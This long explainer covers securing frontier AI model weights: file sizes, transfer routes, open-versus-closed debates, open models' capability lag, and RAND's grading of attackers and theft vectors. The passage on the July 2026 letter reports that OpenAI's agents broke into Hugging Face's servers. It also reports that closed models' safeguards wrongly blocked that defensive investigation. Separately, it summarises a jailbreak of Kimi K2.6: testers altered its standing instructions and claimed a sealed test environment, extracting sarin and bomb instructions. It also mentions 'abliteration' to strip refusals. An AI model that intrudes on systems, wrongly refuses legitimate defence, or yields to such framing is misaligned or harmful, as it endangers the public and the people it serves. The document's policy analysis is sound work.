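# Frontier AI model weights: limiting transfer to high-risk parties and preventing theft

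## Model weights and the ways they change hands

Model weights are the numbers that hold what an AI model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of these numbers, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the company that built it. This makes weights worth stealing, and it means a developer that hands them over, by contract or by publication, cannot easily take them back. The stakes are highest for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at the time.

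### From training to a file

A neural network, the type of program behind nearly all current AI, passes data through layers of small processing nodes. Each connection between two nodes has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "parameters" for a slightly wider set of learned numbers, which includes both weights and biases. The distinction hardly matters for security, because the same file holds both.

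Training sets a model's weights. The network starts with roughly random weights and produces an output, then the training software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and, according to Bengio and colleagues, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with smaller, more carefully chosen data and with feedback on its answers. Developers also use post-training to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so someone who can edit the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

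Inference is the use of the finished model, in which chips run a user's question through the weights to produce an answer. It costs far less than training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about 750 words' worth). Those prices are old, but the gap remains in newer models. The French developer Mistral trained its 675-billion-parameter model, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, according to the company's *Mistral 3*. According to NVIDIA's page on the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, it runs on a single node, usually one server with eight chips, if the operator compresses the weights. One node will not serve millions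 of customers, but a thief or a hostile government may not need it to.

RAND lists two prerequisites for abusing a stolen model, besides the weights. The first is enough computing power for inference. The second is the architecture, the structure of the network before training begins, which a capable thief might work out from the shape of the weights. In practice, a thief also needs people who know how to run such a system. NVIDIA warns that Mistral Large 3 can be hard to deploy efficiently on constrained resources, even though its developer wants others to be able to run it. Someone who stole a closed company's weights would have to write or adapt the inference code without help. This would take good engineers and is probably beyond amateurs, though it is much less work than training the model.

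Weights are also different from the know-how behind them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, describe weights as a discrete digital object that a company can keep in one place, whereas training techniques are scattered over code, documents, conversations and the memories of staff. A party that gets the weights can run today's model but may still be unable to build the next one, although weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

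### How large the file is

The size follows from two quantities, the number of parameters and the number of bits that store each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits (two bytes), and 0.5 terabytes at 4 bits. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization, and people do it routinely. For example, Red Hat's *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16* (2025) is a version of Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Red Hat, a software company, cut the model from 16 bits to 4, which reduced the disk space and chip memory it needs by about 75%.

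Real file sizes are close to the formula's results but don't match them exactly. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, gave the size of Kimi K2 as 1.03 terabytes, or about 8 bits per parameter, and that of its successor K2 Thinking, also a trillion parameters, as 594 gigabytes. Pure 4-bit storage would take 500 gigabytes, and the successor's file is presumably larger because some parts of the model keep a higher precision. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the developer's own description, calls the resulting savings in memory and delay "lossless". That claim is about a model built for 4 bits, and a thief who compresses a model that wasn't built for it may well lose some quality.

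Newer models are bigger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 5.6 terabytes at 16. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on any given token. In K3, that part has 104 billion parameters, or 3.7% of the total. The part in use changes unpredictably from token to token, so the operator has to keep all the parameters loaded, and a thief who wants the full model has to take the whole file. Featherless AI's *How to run Kimi K3 locally* explains that the total number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs, while the number active determines how much computing it needs.

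Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish parameter counts, so outsiders have to rely on passing remarks about model size. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, for example, described Claude's weights as a "terabyte-sized file" when Anthropic had roughly 300 employees.

A terabyte of data fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 2 terabytes take about four and a half hours to transfer, and half a terabyte takes a little over one. RAND nonetheless considers the size of model weights an advantage for the defender, because a transfer that large is easier to notice or block than the theft of a password or a design document. An egress limit, which caps how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights, relies on the file being large. Quantization makes such a limit less effective because it shrinks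 the file.

### Access, possession and imitation

Most people who use a frontier model have access to it without having its weights. The weights stay on machines that the developer controls, and users send in text and receive text back. A model offered only in this way is called a closed-weight model. Bengio and colleagues place the forms of access on a scale, from a chat application, to an interface that lets other companies' programs send requests (an API), to an interface that lets customers have the model further trained on their own data, still without receiving the weights.

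Possession means having the file, which allows everything that access allows, plus inspecting the model, altering it and copying it for somebody else. In an interview for CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control your dealings with the helper, while others let you take it home. A model is open-weight when its developer lets anyone download the weights. Many people call such models "open source", but that term usually implies more, including the training code and data and a licence with few restrictions.

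A party can also partly copy a model's behavior without possessing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the same abilities. US security agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The new model has its own, different weights. Securing the original weights does not prevent distillation because they are never transferred.

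Inside a company, too, people can have access to a model without possessing its weights. RAND points out that most staff and programs that use a model have no need to read the full weights, so a developer can put the file behind an interface that answers queries but does not allow copying. The developer cannot easily keep the file offline, however, because paying customers expect the model to be available all day.

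### The routes to possession

Weight transfer here means giving another party a copy of the weights, whether by contract, hosting or publication. Theft and leaks also give another party a copy, but without the developer's consent.

An outsider may break into the developer's systems and copy the weights. Moving data out of a protected system without permission is called exfiltration. Someone with legitimate access may also copy the weights or help a thief do so, a risk known as the insider threat. Or the developer may give the weights to a partner, tester or customer, who then passes them on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024, referring to models from Meta and Mistral.

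Weights also change hands in the ordinary course of business. Many developers train and run their models on rented machines, so a cloud company has the weights in its data centres from the start. If those data centres are abroad, the weights are also within reach of another state's laws and police. Encrypting the stored file gives only limited protection, because the chips have to compute on the decrypted weights. Confidential computing is meant to close that gap with hardware that keeps its memory encrypted while software runs and can prove which code is running. A customer such as a bank or a defence ministry may want the model installed on its own premises so that its data never leave. A developer may also publish the weights.

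The choice of recipient matters in each of these cases because some recipients are high-risk parties, meaning people, companies or states judged likely to misuse weights, pass them on or fail to protect them. Even an honest customer can be high-risk if its security is weak, because it can be the easiest target for thieves.

The table shows what a developer can still do after each route, with plain access in the first row for comparison. The entries for hosting and installation depend a good deal on the contract and on who operates the machines.

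| Route | Monitor use | Refuse requests | Withdraw the model | Patch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through a service, no transfer | Yes | Yes | Yes, by closing accounts | Yes, for every user at once |
| Hosting on another party's machines | Yes, while the developer runs the service | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if the host really deletes its copy | Yes |
| Installation on a customer's premises | Only through records the customer shares | Only through safeguards built into the delivered system | Through the contract, or a technical lock if it holds | If the customer installs the update |
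| Publication | No | Only through trained-in refusals, which users can remove | No | Only for users who choose to update |
| Leak by an authorised recipient | No | As for publication | No, though the developer can sue the recipient | No |
| Theft by an outsider or an insider | No | As for publication | No, though police may pursue a known thief | No |

In a recent example of the first row, Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned and reported the accounts and, according to CBS News, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. If these people had been running the model on their own hardware, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing or cut off their access.

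Trained-in refusals still offer some protection after a transfer, since many users lack the skill and motive to remove them. But the skill is spreading. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, under the search term "abliteration", the hobbyists' word for editing a model so that it stops refusing. Many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals, so the number is better evidence of how easy the editing has become than of how many dangerous models exist.

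A developer that has lost control of a copy of its weights has only weak remedies. It can ask hosting sites to remove the file, which Bengio and colleagues think significantly hinders casual users but does little to stop determined ones. If it embedded an identifying pattern in the weights beforehand, it can try to trace a copy that turns up later, but making such patterns survive changes to the model is an unsolved problem. It can also keep the weights of its next model private. The stolen model does not improve by itself, and how long it stays valuable depends on how quickly the rest of the field advances.

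### Terms and kinds of evidence

An attack vector is a distinct route by which an attacker could reach the weights, such as a bribed employee or a flaw in the software that runs the model. RAND sorts attackers into five grades of operational capacity, from amateurs (OC1) to the most capable states (OC5). It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a set of measures meant to stop the attacker grade of the same number (RAND, 2024). An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to foreign recipients or give them access to it.

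Hardly any of this evidence comes from documented thefts. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is consistent with RAND's count of leaks, because someone who already has a copy can leak it without a break-in. The lack of confirmed public cases is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

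Readers therefore have to rely on sources other than the incident record, and these vary in what they can support. The soundness of arguments about who should hold weights does not depend on that record. Estimates of what attackers can do come from experts, 32 of whom RAND interviewed, and some of what those experts know is secret. Security standards describe what a company would have to build. Experiments can show that a defence works on a test system, but not that anyone has installed it. Laws and export rules establish duties but do not show whether companies comply. Companies publish accounts of their own security and of their decisions to release or withhold a model, usually without the detail an outsider would need to check them. Press reports sometimes fill the gap. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, for instance, relays a Financial Times story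 that places both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The story relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it.

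## Arguments for and against limiting who may hold weights

The case for limiting who may hold weights starts from the fact that once someone else has a copy, the developer can't recall it, keep its safeguards in place or see how it is used. The holder may also have much less to lose than the developer does. This doesn't make every model dangerous to share. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps its own weights closed, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026. The case for limits therefore also depends on whether the model would let its holder do serious harm that they couldn't already do with something else.

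### The case for restriction

A developer can publish a withheld model later but can't recall a published one, which is a reason to wait when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights, concedes that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls the risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". However, waiting deprives people who would have used the model well, and it achieves little if another company is about to publish something equally capable.

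AISI notes that people with access to a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training without much trouble. Its testers hardly needed to do so with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after they asked again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports similar results from SaferAI, a safety nonprofit that tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use-biology tasks, according to the article, while Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test.

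That contrast partly reflects how the two companies trained their models. Nobody had to remove refusals from GLM-5.2, whereas a stolen copy of Opus 4.7 would still have them at first. Evaluators at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 possibly more resistant to manipulative prompts than other Chinese open models. But they added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can circumvent its safeguards, however robust they are. This is more relevant to theft than the contrast is, because a thief could circumvent a stolen model's safeguards in the same way.

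Manipulative prompts also work on closed models, but their developers can see the attempts and respond. CBS News describes how Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 to produce bomb-making instructions and a recipe for the nerve agent sarin. The researchers tampered with the model's standing instructions and told it that it was running in a sealed test environment. The exercise took a week, which on a hosted service would give the developer many chances to notice.

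A developer also answers to customers, courts and regulators. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in the summer of 2026, after the company and the White House disagreed about how serious a security flaw was. A stolen copy of either model would have kept running. A customer that received the weights under contract would still face legal and reputational pressure, so this argument for limiting who may hold weights applies mainly to thieves and to governments that no court can reach.

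### What makes a party high-risk

A developer can choose who receives its model's weights only if it doesn't publish them, because publication makes them available to everyone. When it picks a customer, a cloud host or a country for its data centres, it has four things to consider.

A recipient's intent is the most obvious consideration in deciding who may hold weights, and the hardest to observe. In Anthropic's post, Amodei says his main fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He also worries about cyberattacks and biological attacks by anyone. But a recipient's intentions can change when its owners or government change, and it would still have its copy of the weights.

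Computing power determines how much a party could do with the weights. A state with plenty of chips but weaker models of its own could quickly deploy a stolen model at scale. A small group without chips could do less, although it could still sell the weights or post them online.

Jurisdiction matters because a government may be able to order a company on its territory to hand over the weights, whatever the company has promised the developer. It also determines whether the developer could enforce its contract with the company.

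The last consideration is how well the recipient would protect its copy. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues surveyed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority, and the report describes state threats to AI labs as more than any single company can handle alone. Some of its authors disclose that they work for or own firms that sell AI security services, so they have an interest in the threat being taken seriously. If the report is right about the labs, though, a bank or ministry with its own copy is unlikely to protect it any better.

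Weak protection also adds up across recipients. Suppose that ten customers hold copies and that each has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18% in one year, and 1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45% in three years.

The 2% figure is invented, and real customers' risks aren't independent, since a flaw in shared software could expose several at once. The calculation still shows why a developer might refuse a customer it trusts completely, because each copy adds another chance of a loss that nobody can undo.

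### Chips and staff

An opponent of costly security could argue that most thieves are already harmless, because using stolen weights also takes chips and engineers. The need for chips does limit what many thieves could do. A criminal gang doesn't have the huge number of chips needed to serve a frontier model to millions of people.

However, an attacker needs much less computing power than a company serving millions of people. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. One attempt of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at advertised prices, so a thousand attempts would cost about $85,000. A thief would probably run the model less efficiently than Anthropic does, but wouldn't pay Anthropic's profit margin. Even at ten times the price, a well-funded criminal group could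 afford a thousand attempts, and a state could afford them easily.

The need for skilled staff is a similar obstacle. A company that already builds and serves its own large models has the right engineers and much of the right code, and would mostly need to adapt that code to an unfamiliar design. The need for chips and staff therefore reduces the risk from amateurs more than the risk from states.

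### How far open models lag behind

Another objection is that thieves may gain little from stolen weights, even if they can use them. If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, the thief has gained only those months. One advantage of this objection is that the lag is measurable, and several people have measured it.

In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months in general capability, measured by an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. They redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and counted the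 closed model as significantly better if the open model beat it in fewer than 5% of the redraws.

The four-month test is generous to the open model because it shows only that a tie can't be ruled out. When Edwards and Emberson required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. Six months is therefore arguably the better number for judging when a stolen model stops being more capable than open ones. Edwards and Emberson add that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones and closed labs don't always release their best models.

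AISI measured hacking ability separately. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, at every level from novice to expert. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it used fewer simulated networks and they had no active defenders. In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months, so the gap had narrowed by mid-2026.

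It is less clear that the gap has kept narrowing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on the score of GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, on Epoch's own cyber index. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. SaferAI's evaluation, which also covers biology, places GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, a result too imprecise to refine the estimate much. In December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind, a difference of almost three months between two open models available at the same time.

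The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in Asia and American labs have improved their defences against distillation. This projection is based on press reports, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

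### What a thief could do in the meantime

Suppose that someone steals a closed model on the day of its release, that open models match it four months later, and that the thief needs one month to get it running. The thief's exclusive advantage lasts three months:

exclusive advantage = lag of open models − time to deploy = 4 − 1 = 3 months

"Exclusive" here means unsupervised use that others can't yet have, since the developer's customers can already use the same model with safeguards. The table keeps deployment at an assumed one month and varies the lag.

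| Measurement | Open model | Lag | Exclusive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, generous test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, strict test | Best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months | 5 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 3 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | Just under 6 months |
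| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | 5 to 6 months |
| Raschka, closed models' earlier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | About 2 months |

The date of the theft also matters. In the original example, a thief who takes the model two months before its release has five months left, while one who takes it two months after release has only one.

A three-month lead over open models is long enough for a thief to do lasting damage. An intruder can copy a company's secrets or plant hidden access in its network within days, and neither problem goes away when an open model catches up. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Theft cuts that period short, because at least one attacker has those abilities as soon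 as the copy is running. The damage could be worse in biology. Amodei argues in Anthropic's post that a sufficiently capable model might help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, an attacker would need a lead of less than three months.

The danger continues after the exclusive period, because everyone else can then do the same things. If the catch-up objection is correct, securing one company's weights only delays the spread of a capability. Whether the delay outweighs the drawbacks depends largely on how defenders use the time.

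The calculation doesn't hold if the developer never releases the model. The measured lags run from one public release to another, so they are weak evidence of how long open developers would take to match a model that nobody outside the company can use. Rivals couldn't train on its outputs and might not know it existed. They might still match it within months through their own work, or take much longer. Until then, the thief would be the only outsider with the model, and defenders wouldn't have had even supervised access to help them prepare. A company may also have held the model back because it was dangerous, so unreleased models may be the ones that most need protecting.

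### Weights or know-how

Some people argue that the leading labs should guard their training techniques before their weights. Techniques can help a rival build one model after another, they say, so a government that wants to overtake those labs should prefer techniques to weights.

Whether losing weights or losing techniques is worse depends on the thief. Techniques are valuable to a state with enough chips for large training runs and enough researchers to apply what it learns, though the benefits still take months to arrive. Weights are more useful to those who can't train a frontier model, including every criminal group and most governments, but they also offer a quick gain to a state that can train one. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted put two measures for protecting weights, encrypted processing and tamper-resistant hardware, among their top ten priorities. That supports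 treating weights as a serious target, though it doesn't settle whether weights or techniques are more valuable.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The debate over publishing weights intensified when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model came close to the leading American models, and this prompted the open letter. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, led the effort. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune on 24 July, counted 25 signatories, while PPC Land gives 77 for the same day. By 3 August, Microsoft listed more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed although most of their models are closed, leaving Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined.

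The signatories urge the US government not to prohibit open weights. They argue that open models let schools, hospitals and small firms use advanced AI without paying what frontier models cost, and let customers keep control of their data and change suppliers. They also argue that because attackers already use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models that they can inspect, modify and run themselves.

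After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the company tried to reverse-engineer the attack with closed models such as Claude Opus, but their safeguards wrongly classified the work as hacking and blocked it. According to CBS News, the company used open-weight models instead. The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from models that nobody else can switch off, but weaker evidence that they need the weights of the most capable models, because existing open models were good enough to help. Closed developers could also loosen their safeguards for vetted defenders without sharing any weights, although a company that has just been hacked may not want to send its logs to another firm.

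Amodei rejects the general claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, citing mainly biology, and wants testing to settle the question. The balance probably differs by field. In software, the model that finds a flaw can often help write the fix, but the fix protects only people who install it. Some open developers also see a need to give defenders a head start. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), though that is a short time to patch the world's software.

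The signatories also warn about concentrated power. If only a few companies hold advanced models, they argue, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders can't detect when a closed model fails or someone misuses it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible but adds that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated actors. These are serious objections to a legal ban on publishing weights, but much weaker objections to a company keeping its own weights secret. If open models do catch up within months, secrecy doesn't give a company lasting control, and people who rely on the catch-up objection can't easily claim that it does. A ban would be different because it would stop open models from catching up. Theft does little to spread power, since a thief who wants an advantage has good reason to keep the copy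 private.

Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, and it does sell access to closed models. NVIDIA, on the other side of the debate, sells the chips that open models run on. Amodei replies in Anthropic's post that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would achieve little, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He considers chip controls the most direct way to stop an authoritarian government from building models more powerful than America's. But a government that stole an American model's weights would have the trained model without needing the chips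 to train it.

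## Expert estimates of who could steal weights, and how

How likely such a theft is depends on who attempts it and how. There is no public record of thefts to estimate this from, so RAND (2024) asked experts. Sella Nevo and five co-authors listed 38 attack vectors and estimated how well five grades of attacker could carry out each one. RAND used these estimates to decide which protections belong in each of its security levels, so any mistakes in the estimates also affect its advice to companies.

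### How RAND gathered the estimates

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security, and four more had previously worked at such companies. Six were government specialists in information security for national security, six were prominent in the security industry, and two were experts on insider threats. More than half had therefore worked at AI companies, which is valuable because outsiders seldom see how those companies store their weights. The government group was much smaller, though it probably knew the most about what hostile states can do.

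The researchers took candidate vectors from published work and from the interviews, then searched for evidence that someone had used each one successfully against a real digital system. They kept a vector if they found such evidence, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts said that it had happened but that the evidence wasn't public. The last rule added a few advanced methods that states use. It's sensible, since states hide their best methods, but readers have to take those entries on trust.

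The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them a combined draft and asked what they would change, and finally held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. RAND disregarded claims that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that one type of attacker couldn't do something several attackers of that type had already done. The published scores are rough averages, or in RAND's words a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion.

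### Five grades of attacker

RAND defines each level of operational capacity by the people, time and money that go into one operation, and by what the attackers already have when they start.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
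| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Professional hackers working alone |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and specialists in physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
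| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The grades describe operations, so one state can appear in two of them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. The first figure is plausible, because American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a Washington Post report that RAND cites. A developer worried about states therefore has to consider both how capable a state is and how badly it wants the developer's weights.

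The budgets leave out tools that the attackers already own. A state that has a secret way into a common web browser can use it again at little extra cost, even if a newcomer would have to pay hundreds of thousands of dollars for one.

OC3 combines two dissimilar threats, insiders and criminal syndicates. An insider may have little money and no hacking skill but can already reach sensitive systems, while a syndicate has money and hacking skill but no inside access. RAND groups them because it thinks stopping either takes a similar investment. However, the measures only partly overlap, so a company could be well protected against a syndicate and still be vulnerable to theft by its own staff.

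### Nine kinds of route

Four of RAND's nine categories cover what most people would call hacking. The first is running unauthorised code on a machine, usually by exploiting a flaw in its software. The WannaCry ransomware did this to 200,000 computers in 150 countries. The most valuable flaws are "zero-days", which the software's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Stuxnet, an attack on Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four of them.

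An attacker can also compromise existing credentials, meaning the passwords and keys of legitimate users. Uber lost control of internal systems in 2022 after someone deceived an employee with targeted messages. A more ambitious attacker may undermine the access control system itself, including its encryption and login mechanisms. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the devices it sold to other governments. The fourth category is bypassing the security system altogether, through forgotten copies or entrances that the main defences don't protect. In 2023 Microsoft used an access token with overly broad permissions and accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, almost seven times the size of Kimi K3's weights at 16 bits per parameter.

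AI-specific vectors exploit the software and hardware used to build and run models, or the models' answers. In December 2022, attackers got a malicious component into a preview version of PyTorch, a common toolkit for building models, that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. Researchers have also recovered a small part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending queries through the normal paid interface. RAND also counts distillation as an AI-specific vector.

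Attackers can sometimes reach data or networks that are supposed to be inaccessible. The CIA once picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine in an embassy with microphones in an office below. One expert told RAND that classified networks, which are supposed to have no link to the internet, still had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

Unauthorised physical access ranges from a stolen laptop to an armed assault. Thieves posing as overnight janitors attached keystroke recorders to computers at a London bank, and soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. In a supply chain attack, the attacker gets in through a company that the victim depends on. The retailer Target exposed the financial information of 110 million customers after intruders broke into its heating and ventilation contractor and used that firm's access.

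The last category is human intelligence, which means recruiting, threatening or deceiving people. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside the American intelligence community for well over a decade, after her recruiters appealed to her opposition to US policy in Central America. RAND points out that recruiters needn't reveal whom they work for. They could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a small favour would help slow it down. A developer that screens its staff only for debt and greed would miss people who could be recruited through their beliefs.

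These precedents are good evidence that the routes exist, but the success rate is hard to estimate from them because RAND collected successes and nobody knows how many attempts failed. Apart from the partial recovery of OpenAI's weights, none of the targets was a frontier model, and many had weaker protection than a frontier developer would give its weights.

### What the scores mean

The table in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* scores each vector from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. Ten of the 38 rows are below.

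| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software flaws that already have a fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using single zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding existing flaws in machine-learning systems | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
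| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Working out the weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reading leaked signals, such as sound or power use | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Seizing the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The scores in the row on machine-learning systems span the whole scale. RAND estimates that an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software and hardware that a model runs on, while a leading state has more than an 80% chance. A criminal syndicate scores 4. RAND thinks machine-learning software is less secure than most software because it develops so quickly and relies on so much outside code.

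Of the 38 vectors, none scores 4 or 5 for OC1, while 2 do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. The two largest increases, of 11 vectors each, come with the move from a lone professional (OC2) to organised groups and insiders (OC3), and from a routine state operation (OC4) to one that a top state makes a priority (OC5).

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even when several more steps remain, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attacker would get them. RAND also assumes that the target is an average technology company with only basic security, plus any particular defence that the attack vector is about beating. Many of the scores are therefore too high for OpenAI and Anthropic if, as the press has reported, both companies are near RAND's third security level.

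Low scores also need careful interpretation, because they reflect willingness as well as ability. RAND doubts that seizing a data centre would be very hard for a capable state, but doing so would be enormously costly and would probably provoke retaliation, which helps explain why even OC5 scores only 2. If a state came to see one model as decisive in a war, the state's score could rise even if its forces stayed the same.

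### Why many weak routes matter

A company can be fairly safe against each route and still be likely to lose its weights. Suppose that an attacker has ten complete routes to them, each with a 10% chance of success, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The inputs are invented, but they show that a low score should not be very reassuring. RAND would give its lowest score, "likely infeasible", to an attack with a 10% chance of success. The same arithmetic applies if ten different groups each try one such route. It also explains why RAND advises against perfecting one defence while neglecting others, since a company that has fixed every flaw in its software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

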